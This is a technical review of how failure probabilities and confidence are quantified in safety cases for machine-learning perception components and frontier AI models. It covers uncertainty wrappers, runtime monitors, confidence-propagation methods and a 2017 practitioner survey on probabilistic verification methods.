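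A guarantee for an object detector may also leave out the most dangerous error. Some conformal methods draw a box that contains a pedestrian with 95% probability, given that the detector has found the pedestrian. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that such a guarantee ignores missed objects. A team can keep the share of missed pedestrians below a chosen limit by calibrating the score at which the detector reports an object. Enlarging the boxes doesn't work on images where the detector finds nothing, which is why two of three pretrained detectors in a study of railway signals could not meet the permitted miss rate.

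### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper groups a finished model's outputs by situation and needs no access to the model's internals. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies one to traffic-sign recognition. Engineers first list conditions that could impair recognition, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. An algorithm then builds a decision tree, a series of questions about these conditions, to separate reliable outputs from unreliable ones.

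Each leaf, or end point, of the tree represents one group of situations. The team runs fresh calibration data through the tree, counts the errors in each leaf, and computes an upper confidence bound on the failure rate there, as it would for any other test. In use, the wrapper finds the leaf for the current image and attaches that leaf's bound to the output. Another component estimates the chance that the model is outside its intended conditions, for example from the car's GPS position.

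*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers wrappers preferable for safety because, unlike ensembles or Bayesian networks, they take a required confidence level into account. The guarantee depends on the calibration data, which, according to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), must represent the intended use and be separate from the data used to build the decision tree. The study also cites a comparison with deep ensembles in which wrappers were especially helpful when training data were scarce, though two of the method's developers ran that comparison.

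Groß and colleagues tested their wrapper on series of ten images taken as a car approaches a German traffic sign, with simulated rain, darkness, dirt and other defects. The network misread 7.9% of the images. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image. The researchers then compared several ways of estimating the uncertainty of the vote. In the table, lower figures are better, and overconfidence is the part of the error that comes from underestimating the failure rate.

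| Method | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the failure estimates for all images | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Use the lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Use the highest estimate | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Wrapper that takes the whole series into account | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the failure estimates for successive images understates the risk because errors in those images tend to occur together. For five images with an 8% failure estimate each, the product is only about 3 in a million. The new wrapper avoids this by using features of the series, such as the share of images that agree with the vote. For 65.9% of cases, it gave its lowest guaranteed failure bound, 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence.

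There are two reasons to doubt the 99.9% confidence. The calibration data contained about 110,000 images, but Groß and colleagues made them by adding different defects to pictures of only 392 signs. If each sign counts as one test, like the video clips earlier, the bound could be no lower than 1.7%, even with no errors on any of the 392. The 99.9% also applies to each leaf separately, so in a tree with 40 leaves the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 4%.

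Wrappers need a lot of data to support stricter claims. A leaf with 200 calibration cases, the minimum that Groß and colleagues allowed, can't have a 99.9% confidence bound below 3.4%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 would take about 69,000 error-free cases in a single leaf. The bound also covers only the leaf's average failure rate. If no question in the tree concerns umbrellas, a person under an umbrella in clear daylight gets the same low failure bound as everyone else in that leaf.

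### Letting the estimate trigger a fallback

A runtime monitor can compare each uncertainty estimate with a limit and intervene when the estimate exceeds it. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) lists possible responses for a car: switch to a simpler algorithm with proven safety, reduce speed, ask the driver to take over, or perform a manoeuvre that minimises risk.

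The car's response to a monitor's alarm determines which error the monitor prevents. Borg and colleagues designed SMIRK's safety cage to prevent ghost braking, but it rejects unfamiliar images, so it can also make the car ignore a real pedestrian in unusual clothes. The monitor in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) instead stops the car whenever it detects an anomaly, which protects such a pedestrian but causes more ghost braking. A milder response, such as slowing down and warning the driver, makes a false alarm less dangerous.

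Suppose the radar reports an object ahead 100,000 times, and the detector misses 100 pedestrians but gets everything else right. A monitor slows the car whenever the estimated failure probability exceeds a limit. Lowering the limit catches more of the misses but also slows the car more often when the detector is right. These figures are invented but plausible.

| Limit | Misses caught | Misses left | Needless interventions | Needless interventions added per extra miss caught |
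|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 60 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 2,000 | 48 |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 15,000 | 867 |

The first 40 misses can be caught with few needless interventions because their estimates stand out. The last few have estimates much like those of thousands of correct outputs. If a missed pedestrian is 100 times as bad as a needless intervention, the medium limit is the best of the three. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the low limit is barely worth using, though drivers might well turn off a system that slows the car for no reason on 15% of these occasions.

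In general, let M be the harm from a miss and N the harm from a needless intervention. If intervening prevents the miss, it is worthwhile when the failure probability u satisfies

u · M > (1 − u) · N, or u > N / (N + M).

If M is 1,000 times N, the limit is about 0.1%. The lowest bound in Groß and colleagues' study was 0.72%, so a monitor that applied this limit to their bounds would intervene every time. Bounds with 99.9% confidence usually overstate the failure probability, so best estimates are a better basis for deciding when to intervene. Supporting a claim about the remaining failures still requires the confidence bounds.

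Researchers therefore judge monitors on both errors. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* measures the gain in safety separately from progress on the journey, and a car that has stopped scores nothing for the rest of its trip. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) requires a monitor to improve safety without making the system less available.

A monitor also takes computing time, and a car at 70 km/h travels almost two metres in a tenth of a second. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) note in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* that giving a detector of unfamiliar images more time can make it more accurate but leaves less time for the braking network. They designed the two together and reduced risk, a combination of the frequency and severity of failures, by 42.3% with the same computing resources.

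To include a monitor in a safety claim, a team has to know what share of failures it catches. Kläs and colleagues give an example with about 200 failures in 100,000 images of stop signs. The monitor catches 85 of them, or 42.5%, but the lower bound at 99.99% confidence is only about 30%. The share is harder to estimate for a good detector because there are few failures to test the monitor on. If a detector fails ten times in 100,000 tests and the monitor catches all ten, the lower bound on the monitor's catch rate is 74% at 95% confidence. These bounds also apply only to failures like those in the tests, and the monitor may miss the same unusual cases as the detector.

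Kläs and colleagues see no sound way to estimate how often a monitor for unfamiliar inputs would catch them. A team can collect a fair sample of the conditions for which it built the system, but not of everything outside them. Simple checks are an exception. For example, engineers can use fleet records to find how often a GPS check would detect that a car has left Germany. SMIRK's second network is harder to assess, because engineers can measure how often it rejects ordinary pedestrians but not what share of all unfamiliar objects it would reject. Kläs and colleagues still recommend such monitors as a last line of defence, but doubt that they should count towards a numerical safety target.

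## Combining the numbers in a safety case

A car's safety case combines several numbers, including the monitor's catch rate. The top claim concerns the whole car, but the evidence comes from separate tests of the radar, the detector, the monitor and the brakes. Engineers therefore have to divide the car's safety target among these parts and then combine the results. They also have to allow for the chance that some of the evidence is wrong.

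### Dividing a target among the parts

Suppose the braking system is allowed to fail in at most 1 encounter in 1,000. Engineers usually start with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a system failure down into the component failures that could cause it. In this example, any one of three component failures would cause the system to fail, and the engineers hold back part of the allowed failure rate as a safety margin.

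| Cause | Share of the target |
|---|---|
| The radar does not report the pedestrian | 2 in 10,000 |
| The detector misses the pedestrian and the monitor does not notice | 5 in 10,000 |
| The brakes or their controls do not respond | 1 in 10,000 |
| Causes nobody has listed | 2 in 10,000 |

By the union bound, the total stays within 1 in 1,000 even if the parts tend to fail together.

But dividing the target makes testing harder. Showing 5 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes 5,990 clean encounters, compared with 2,995 for the whole system's 1 in 1,000. If each of the three parts has its own 95% bound, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 15%. Keeping 95% confidence overall requires 98.3% for each part, which raises the count for the detector and monitor to 8,187. Dividing a target mainly helps when some of the parts, such as the brakes, already have a long service record.

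Kläs and colleagues take the system's own target from an existing safety standard or from a general criterion of acceptable risk, such as a positive risk balance, which requires automated driving to do less harm than human driving.

### When the detector and the monitor miss the same person

For parts that back each other up, engineers multiply failure probabilities, and then it matters a great deal whether the parts fail together. Suppose the detector misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, and the monitor overlooked 1 in 100 errors in its own tests. If it overlooks the detector's misses at the same rate, both fail in 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 encounters. The general formula is

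P(both fail) = P(detector fails) × P(monitor misses the error, given that the detector fails).

If the monitor misses half of the inputs on which the detector fails, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.5, or 5 in 10,000. That is 50 times as high as before and uses up the whole allowance in the table.

This kind of overlap is likely. Low sun can dazzle a camera that both parts depend on. The National Academies describe a less obvious cause. A network learns to represent only the image features that its training task required. If a new object differs from familiar ones in some other feature, the network's representation of it may look normal, and a monitor that relies on that representation will not detect the difference.

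To measure how often the monitor misses the detector's failures, a team has to observe detector failures. Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1 in 100 takes 299 detector failures, all caught by the monitor. If the detector fails once per 1,000 encounters, collecting them takes about 299,000 encounters. Testing the two parts together for 299,572 encounters with no joint failure would show, also with 95% confidence, that they fail together at most once per 100,000 encounters. Multiplying the two failure rates therefore saves almost no testing unless the team can easily produce realistic failures or has a good argument for independence.

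### Doubt about the bound itself

These figures are all failure probabilities, which describe the car, whereas assurance confidence is the degree of belief that a claim about the car is true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this confidence to trust in a weather forecaster. If it is sunny on 19 of every 20 days for which the forecaster predicted sun, we can be 95% confident in the next forecast of sun.

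A decision-maker needs to combine the two. Let b be the claimed bound on the failure probability and x the doubt, the probability that the bound does not hold. If it holds, the failure probability is at most b. If it does not, the failure probability could be anything up to 1. The overall failure probability can therefore be as high as

b(1 − x) + x.

With b at 1 in 100,000 and a doubt of 5%, this is just over 5%. To support an overall figure of 1 in 10,000, x must stay below

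(0.0001 − 0.00001) / (1 − 0.00001) ≈ 0.00009,

or about 9 in 100,000. The assessor would have to be 99.991% sure of the bound.

Very few assessors could justify such confidence. A more promising approach is to limit the failure probability if the bound is wrong. If that probability is at most w, the formula becomes b(1 − x) + wx, as in Bishop and colleagues' earlier example, and the permitted doubt x rises quickly as w falls.

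| Failure probability if the bound is wrong | Doubt permitted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls this sort of calculation "chain of confidence" reasoning. A simple backup system or a separate series of track tests could supply the limit w. The evidence for w has to be independent of the evidence for b, or the same mistake could undermine both.

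Doubt that comes only from a limited number of tests is much less harmful than the worst-case formula suggests. After 29,955 clean encounters, an assessor with a uniform prior is 95% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. The remaining 5% lies mostly just above that bound, so the average failure probability is only about 1 in 30,000. Doubt about assumptions can be more harmful, because if the test encounters did not resemble real ones, or the people who judged the outputs made mistakes, the tests set no limit on how often the car fails.

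### One calculation for tests, use and monitoring

Kläs and colleagues put some of these assumptions into the calculation. In their example, a component has to recognise stop signs on public streets in Germany. It may miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and they want 99.99% confidence. To show this by testing alone, a team with 100,000 images of stop signs must see fewer than 149 misses.

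They then allow for use outside the intended conditions. A car might cross into France, or Germany might change the design of its signs. Nobody can test for everything that lies outside the intended conditions, so they assume that the component always fails there. A monitor and a GPS check reduce the risk again. Finally, some of the labels in the test set may be wrong, and they assume that every wrong label hides a real miss. Taken together, the requirement is

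(t + l) · (1 − o − d) + o · (1 − g) ≤ 0.002.

Here t is the upper bound on the failure rate in tests, l is the share of wrong labels, and o is the share of use outside the intended conditions. The monitor catches a share d of the misses, and the GPS check catches a share g of the out-of-scope use. Strictly, the factor (1 − o − d) should be (1 − o)(1 − d), but the difference is negligible here. With o = 0.05%, d = 30% and g = 49.5%, the highest permitted values of t are as follows.

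| Included in the calculation | Perfect labels | 1 in 1,000 labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Out-of-scope use as well | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| The monitor as well | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| The GPS check as well | 0.25% | 0.15% |

Wrong labels make the largest difference. If tests are the only evidence, wrong labels lower the limit from fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images to fewer than 64. At this rate of wrong labels, no detector could meet a target of 1 in 10,000.

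The calculation handles dependence between the detector and the monitor correctly, because the 30% figure is the lower bound calculated earlier from the detector's own failures. That figure is less convincing for misses hidden by wrong labels. Kläs and colleagues point out that hard-to-label images also tend to be hard for the detector, and they may well be hard for the monitor too. If we assume the monitor catches none of those misses, the last entry in the table falls from 0.15% to 0.11%.

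A detector with 200 misses in 100,000 images would not pass under any row. At 99.99% confidence, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.26%.

The calculation covers only part of what can go wrong with the data. It assumes that the test images are new to the detector and representative of German streets. Experts have to supply some of the figures for out-of-scope use. Kläs and colleagues also don't want a team to stop work once it meets the target. Their safety case has a separate branch arguing that the developers reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable, because a detector might meet a lenient target and still have faults that its developers could easily have fixed.

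### Evidence about the causes of failure

Kläs and colleagues do not count evidence from the design and construction of the network towards the target. Burton uses this evidence by tracing a failure back to its causes. A flaw in the training data or the network's architecture leaves a weakness in the trained model. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose the weakness and cause a wrong output. The car does something dangerous if no later check corrects the output. The chain might look like this for the child who walks away from the car.

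| Link in the chain | Example | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Few training images show children from behind | An audit of the training data |
| Weakness | The network relies too much on faces | Targeted tests, or inspection of what the network responds to |
| Triggering condition | A child walks away from the car | Records of how often this happens |
| Wrong output | "No pedestrian" | The failure rate in tests |
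| Missing correction | The monitor accepts the output | The share of errors the monitor catches |

Burton argues that a measured failure rate is usually not enough by itself, because nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs on real roads. If engineers understand what triggers the failures, they can judge whether the test set contained enough of those triggers and how far the measured rate is likely to apply on real roads.

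An audit of training data can reduce the doubt x about a bound or justify a stronger prior, but someone has to judge by how much, because the audit doesn't yield a number that engineers could multiply with the others. Burton also expects the goals to conflict, as they do when fewer missed pedestrians mean more ghost braking. Engineers would then have to go through the whole cycle several times. For many applications, Burton expects no convincing argument to be possible unless the developer narrows the operating conditions or accepts a system that is available less often.

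### What the newer standards require in numbers

IEC 61508 specifies a range of failure probabilities for each integrity level, but the newer standards for automated vehicles mostly leave the figures to the developer.

ISO 21448 requires a developer to set a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal, and validation targets that testing must reach to show that the vehicle meets the criterion. Burton adds that developers can pass both down to subsystems such as perception. For instance, a developer might accept one dangerous case of ghost braking per million hours. By the rule of three, a matching validation target would be three million hours without one.

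ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's 2024 specification for AI components, builds on ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. Developers derive an AI component's requirements from the vehicle's, so the component's numbers also depend on how they divided the vehicle's target.

UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to keep a safety case up to date. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and someone has to act. Some indicators count harm that has already happened, such as accidents. Others track early warning signs, such as a rising number of low-confidence classifications.

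### Passing confidence up an argument

The top claim of a safety case rests on smaller claims, which rest on others or directly on evidence. Several methods calculate confidence in the top claim from an assessor's confidence in the lowest ones. The result depends heavily on how the smaller claims support the larger one. Bloomfield and Rushby show this with three claims in which an assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

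| Relation between the three claims | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, independent | Product | 61% |
| All must hold, each building on the one before | Product of conditional probabilities (here 90%, 89% and 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers an equal share of the concerns | Average | 85% |
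| All cover the same concerns | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Each covers all concerns, with independent doubts | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three starting figures give a doubt about the parent claim of between 0.3% and 45%, depending on the rule. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the top two rules, but no longer do so for general use because the results are very low and hardly reflect the argument's structure.

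Averaging can also mislead. It suits a claim about the next encounter, which will be of only one kind. But if the parent claim is that the car controls all three hazards, confidence in it can't exceed 80%, the lowest confidence for any one of them.

**Bayesian networks** deal with dependence explicitly. Each node stands for something uncertain, and arrows show what depends on what. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers derive both a system and its test oracle, the procedure that judges the test results, from the same specification. The inputs are as follows:

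- The specification is correct with 99% probability.
- If it is correct, the system is correct with 99% probability and the oracle with 95%. If it is wrong, these figures fall to 50% and 2%.
- A faulty system passes its tests with 5% probability under a correct oracle and 30% under a bad one. A correct system passes with 100% and 50%.

With these inputs, a faulty system passes about 14% of the time. If an assessor ignored the shared specification and treated the oracle's errors as unrelated to the system's, the figure would be 6.5%. A wrong specification is unlikely, yet it accounts for about 70% of the faulty systems that pass, because it tends to cause errors in both the system and the oracle. Labelling guidelines can have the same effect for a learned component, since a mistake in them affects both the training and test labels.

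Bloomfield and Rushby publish a figure of 33%, but the inputs they print can't produce it, because an average of 5% and 30% can't exceed 30%. They describe the inputs as "plucked from the air" and value the exercise mainly because it makes engineers think about what depends on what.

**Dempster-Shafer theory** splits belief into a part for a claim, a part against it and an uncommitted part. A plain probability of 50% can reflect either balanced evidence or no evidence at all, and this split keeps the two apart. Suppose a fault tree analysis gives a claim 0.7 for, 0.1 against and 0.2 uncommitted, while testing gives it 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Dempster's rule multiplies each part of one by each part of the other. It discards the contradictory combinations, which add up to

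0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19,

and rescales the rest. Combined belief in the claim is then

(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.19) = 0.815,

with 0.111 against and 0.074 uncommitted. The rule assumes that the two sources are independent, which is doubtful if the same engineers produced both.

**Subjective logic** uses the same three parts but can calculate them from counts. With r successes and s failures, belief is r / (r + s + 2), disbelief is s / (r + s + 2), and the uncommitted part is 2 / (r + s + 2), which shrinks as evidence accumulates.

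### Updating confidence while the system runs

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use subjective logic to connect a safety case to UL 4600's indicators. Their example is a simulated car that must detect traffic cones at roadworks. In design-time tests the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance. They then add some uncertainty to allow for doubts about the data.

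In operation, an indicator checks ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Each group of ten frames yields its own opinion, and the method adds this evidence to the existing opinion. It then moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations. Confidence therefore rises slowly over frames without violations and drops as soon as a violation occurs.

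The penalty can be severe. If one frame in ten is a violation, belief in the violation is 1/12, and the method moves that share of the belief in the claim away from it. Starting from the original test counts, belief in the claim falls from 0.956 to 0.876, and recovering takes about 440 consecutive clean groups of frames. Adding one failure to the counts in the ordinary way would hardly have changed the belief.

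Herd and Heinemann chose this rule because they wanted a prompt warning more than an exact Bayesian update. The rule makes sense as an alarm, but its result is not a posterior probability, so an assessor can't use it to calculate the doubt x in the earlier formula.

The starting figure of 0.956 has a similar problem, because it is essentially the share of cones detected rather than confidence in a claim. These tests make it almost certain that the detector finds at least 90% of cones, but they practically rule out a claim that it finds at least 99%.

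The simulator also supplies the true position of every cone. On a real road, the indicator would require another way of identifying the cones the detector missed. Herd and Heinemann assume that successive groups of frames are independent, but they plan to relax this assumption in later work.

### Trying to reproduce the published examples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA examined twelve methods for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. They could rework a published example for ten of the methods, although in one case their figures did not match the published ones. They then changed the inputs to see whether the results stayed plausible, and found a counterexample for nine of the ten.

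The Dempster-Shafer figures above come from one of these examples. Graydon and Holloway extended it to a system with 21 hazards and supposed that the proof for one of them was worthless because someone had entered the wrong premises. Because the evidence for the other 20 hazards was good, belief in the safety of the whole system fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the case would still pass under the method.

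They also merged 19 of the hazards into one without changing the system or the evidence, and report that belief then fell to 0.079, which would reverse the verdict. That figure looks like a mistake, because the three remaining scores (0.8, 0.05 and 0.815) average 0.555, and 0.079 is their sum divided by 21 instead of 3. The arbitrary regrouping still lowers the result considerably, from 0.765 to 0.555, but the method would accept the case both times. If anything, this strengthens the complaint that the method hides bad evidence.

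In a Bayesian network from another paper, the claim that a system was safe depended partly on whether its list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list from 85% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their approach, Assurance 2.0, avoids such results. Reviewers first have to check the logic of the argument and settle every known objection, so a case with a nearly worthless hazard list would never reach the calculation. Their formula also multiplies by confidence in the list, which would give 76.5% in the original example. This deals with the counterexamples but leaves the most important decision, whether the argument is sound, to the reviewers' judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that and treat the numbers as a supplement, useful for comparing arguments or deciding where more evidence would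 help most.

Graydon and Holloway found little evidence in favour of the methods for calculating confidence, and what they found came from an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. In the experiment, the students' judgements differed from one method's results by about one step on its scale, but their own judgements differed by nearly as much when they judged the same argument twice. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different analysts reach similar figures for the same system, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence later have fewer accidents.

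### Safety cases for frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying an AI model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Part of the argument is that the developer would take the model offline within seven days if attackers found a new way to use it. This rests on three claims: the developer detects every novel attack within a day, updates the safety case within five days and takes the model offline within one more day.

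For illustration, they assigned 60%, 90% and 80% confidence to the evidence for these claims, and between 70% and 90% to each of four conditions on which the reasoning depends. Multiplying all seven figures gives 17%. The more cautious rule adds up the doubts, which total 150%, so it gives a confidence of zero.

The 17% comes from invented inputs and doesn't describe any real model, but it shows how fast confidence falls when the parts are combined. To reach 95% overall, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts. With 100 parts, it would need 99.95% in each. Even 95% overall confidence would leave 5% doubt, which is far too much if the possible harm is catastrophic.

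Bloomfield and Rushby later recalculated the example with their newer rules and got 22%, though they left out one of the conditions. The newer rules don't help here because each step depends on the one before, so multiplication is the right method. A developer would do better with two independent ways of detecting attacks, because the doubts are multiplied together when either one is enough. If each had a 10% chance of missing an attack, both would miss it 1% of the time.

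Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the starting figures less subjective by having language models simulate a panel of experts who estimate probabilities. This procedure is easier for others to repeat than one that uses human experts. But a repeatable estimate may still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may make the same errors. Barrett and colleagues concluded that credible figures are very hard to obtain, but found that trying to produce them can improve the safety case.

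One suggestion is that it might help to put the probability inside the claim. A developer could claim that the chance of damage above a stated amount is no more than a stated percentage, instead of claiming that a model poses no unacceptable risk. This weaker claim is easier to believe, but the developer would have to estimate the risk from attacks that nobody has yet seen.

Safety cases for AI models often use numbers as thresholds or comparisons. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), many AI systems have no stable correct answers to test against. Developers may then argue that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, or rely on substitutes such as expert consensus and risk scores.

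A comparison also has a sampling error. Suppose an AI system and human staff each make 50 errors in 1,000 cases. The measured rates are equal, but at 95% confidence the AI system's true error rate could be about 1.6 percentage points higher than the staff's. Lee and colleagues add that nobody may have formally certified the existing system as safe, in which case matching it proves little. The supplier may also update the underlying model outside the system owner's control, and the comparison then applies to a version no longer in use.

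A developer might argue that a model is safe to release because it scored below a threshold on a test of hacking skills. The score measures what the model can do under test conditions. To turn it into a probability of harm, someone would have to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how much it would help them and how often they would succeed.

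## How engineers rated probabilistic methods

Researchers, regulators and standards bodies developed most of the methods described so far. In the summer of 2017, a Swedish project called SMILE asked engineers about such methods. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports that the engineers rated probabilistic methods the least promising of five families of solutions.

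SMILE brought together the research institute RISE, Volvo Cars, the truck maker AB Volvo and two other companies. The researchers collected 64 papers, most of them on checking safety-critical systems that learn, and sorted the proposed solutions into five families. Meanwhile they held six workshops with engineers from the car industry. Then they asked a wider group of practitioners to rate the families.

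### Who answered

The online questionnaire was open from 1 July to 31 August 2017. The researchers invited the project's extended network and advertised in LinkedIn groups for people who develop safety-critical systems. This was a convenience sample, made up of whoever was willing to answer rather than people drawn at random.

Forty-nine practitioners replied, 38 of them working mainly in Europe. Twenty worked in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace, with smaller numbers in railways, the process industry, and government or the military. The most common role was system architect, held by 17 people.

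None of the 49 engineers claimed to be an expert in machine learning. Sixteen could implement a learned component, alone or with guidance, 25 knew the basic concepts, and eight had no knowledge of the subject. Even so, 29 agreed that using machine learning in safety-critical applications would be important to their organisation. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared to check such systems.

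### The ratings

Respondents could call each family "not at all", "slightly", "somewhat", "moderately" or "extremely" promising. The table numbers these answers from 1 to 5.

| Family | What it covers | Median | Most common rating | No rating given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | Mathematical proof that a specification holds | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Control theory | Verifying learned behaviour with the theory of automatic control and self-adaptive systems | 4 | 4 | 13 |
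| Probabilistic methods | Uncertainty calculation, Bayesian analysis, confidence intervals | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Simulated test cases | Creating effective tests, for instance with genetic algorithms | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Process guidelines | Guidance on work such as collecting training data or planning tests | 4 | 3 | 8 |

Probabilistic methods were the only family with a median rating below 4, and Borg and colleagues rank them last, just behind process guidelines. Simulated test cases ranked first. Of the 41 people who gave a rating, 18 called them extremely promising and 12 moderately promising.

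Probabilistic methods received a median rating of 3, or "somewhat promising", so at least 20 of the 39 people who rated them chose that rating or a better one.

Borg and colleagues didn't ask the engineers to explain their ratings. Near the end of the questionnaire, they invited comments on the literature review, particularly its finding that published solutions mostly addressed the opacity of learned systems and the huge number of possible inputs. Of the sixteen people who commented, eight said the findings were not what they had expected, and seven agreed with them. Seven people added concluding thoughts. An aerospace manager wrote that the system must be prepared for the classifier to be wrong, and another respondent called machine learning the "end of predictability". None of the comments that Borg and colleagues describe is about probabilistic methods. Other engineers have explained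 why they distrust such methods, but the survey can't show whether these 49 shared their reasons.

The survey gives little evidence that inexperience explains the rating, although no respondent claimed to be an expert. Respondents who knew more about machine learning tended to rate two of the challenges as more important (correlations of 0.61 and 0.54), but Borg and colleagues mention no such link with the rating of probabilistic methods. They also don't report how well the respondents knew statistics, which may matter more here.

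### How much the ranking can bear

The difference between a median of 3 and a median of 4 may come from very few answers. Thirty-nine people rated probabilistic methods, so a median of 3 means that at most 19 of them (49%) favoured these methods with a 4 or 5. Forty-one rated formal methods, so a median of 4 means that at least 21 of them (51%) did the same. The real difference may be much larger, but Borg and colleagues give counts for only one of the five families, simulated test cases.

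Simulation's lead over probabilistic methods is more secure. Of those who rated simulation, 73% chose 4 or 5, compared with at most 49% for probabilistic methods. Even if all eight people who gave simulation no rating had rated it low, 30 of the 49 would still have chosen 4 or 5, and the median would still be 4.

Missing ratings could have changed the median for probabilistic methods. Ten people did not rate them, and the published figures combine "I don't know" with blank answers. If at least 15 of the 39 raters chose 4 or 5, which is quite possible, ten more ratings of 4 or 5 would have raised the median to 4. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the missing ratings, but control theory had even more of them and still got a median of 4.

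Borg and colleagues report no statistical test of the differences. Because the same people rated all five families, a proper test would compare each person's ratings across families, which requires the individual answers. It would also have to correct for making ten comparisons, one for each pair of families.

Even a clear result from such a test would apply only to people like the 49 who answered. Some of them probably came from the project's own network, and simulation had been a major theme of its workshops, which could have raised the ratings of simulated test cases. The paper announces a discussion of the main threats to validity but doesn't contain one.

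The labels may have influenced the ratings too. The literature review calls one family of methods "test case design", but respondents rated "simulated test cases", which sounds more concrete. The paper doesn't say whether they saw the definitions.

"Probabilistic methods" is a broad label. Uncertainty calculation can make a car slow down when a single image is doubtful. A confidence interval can describe a failure rate over a whole test campaign, and Bayesian analysis can combine that campaign with earlier evidence. An engineer who would have rated uncertainty monitors 5 and numerical claims about very rare failures 1 had to give one rating for both, and might well have chosen 3.

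### What the nine papers proposed

The probabilistic family came from nine papers, six of them published between 2004 and 2007. In the journal version of their study, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) count seven distinct proposals in these papers, compared with eight for formal methods and seven for control theory. Test case design, the practitioners' favourite, was one of the families researchers had studied least. It had only five proposals, and researchers took it up for learned systems only after 2012.

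At least four of the nine papers deal with neural flight controllers. NASA was developing one for a modified F-15 fighter. Its conventional part uses the pilot's commands and sensor readings to work out how the aircraft should move, then calculates how to set the control surfaces. If a surface jams or breaks, the aircraft no longer responds as calculated, and a neural network learns a correction in flight.

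Ground tests can't establish how well an adaptive neural network works, because the network keeps changing in flight. In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann therefore calculate how uncertain the network's output is at each moment. They use the training history and current weights to derive a band around the output that should contain the true value with 95% probability, assuming normally distributed errors.

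In simulation, confidence in the network's output fell when the pilot of an undamaged aircraft gave a command, then recovered as the network adapted. When a control surface got stuck, the confidence band became much wider. In one case, the damage brought the aircraft close to the limit of stability, and the network's output oscillated widely with very low confidence.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated the failure of a canard, a small control surface in front of the wing. The confidence band widened sharply after the failure but was much narrower at later pilot commands, when the network had begun to compensate. Jacklin's *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (2006) shows results from the F-15 project in which the tool reported high confidence and the control errors were small, despite a fault in the tail.

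These bands are useful for monitoring, but they don't support the kind of claim a safety case needs. The 95% applies to one output at one moment and depends on the assumed distribution of errors. It doesn't give the probability that the pilot will lose control of the aircraft.

Zakrzewski, who worked for the aircraft supplier Goodrich, came much closer to that kind of claim. *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* (Zakrzewski, 2004) estimates a network's failure probability by testing it on random inputs. An earlier exact method took exponentially longer as the number of inputs to the network grew. Random testing avoids this because the number of tests needed does not depend on how many inputs the network has.

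Zakrzewski also found that the case of no failures needs far fewer samples than a general-purpose bound does. The rule of three rests on the same reasoning, which Zakrzewski applied to neural networks 13 years before the survey. The paper briefly discusses whether certification authorities might accept it.

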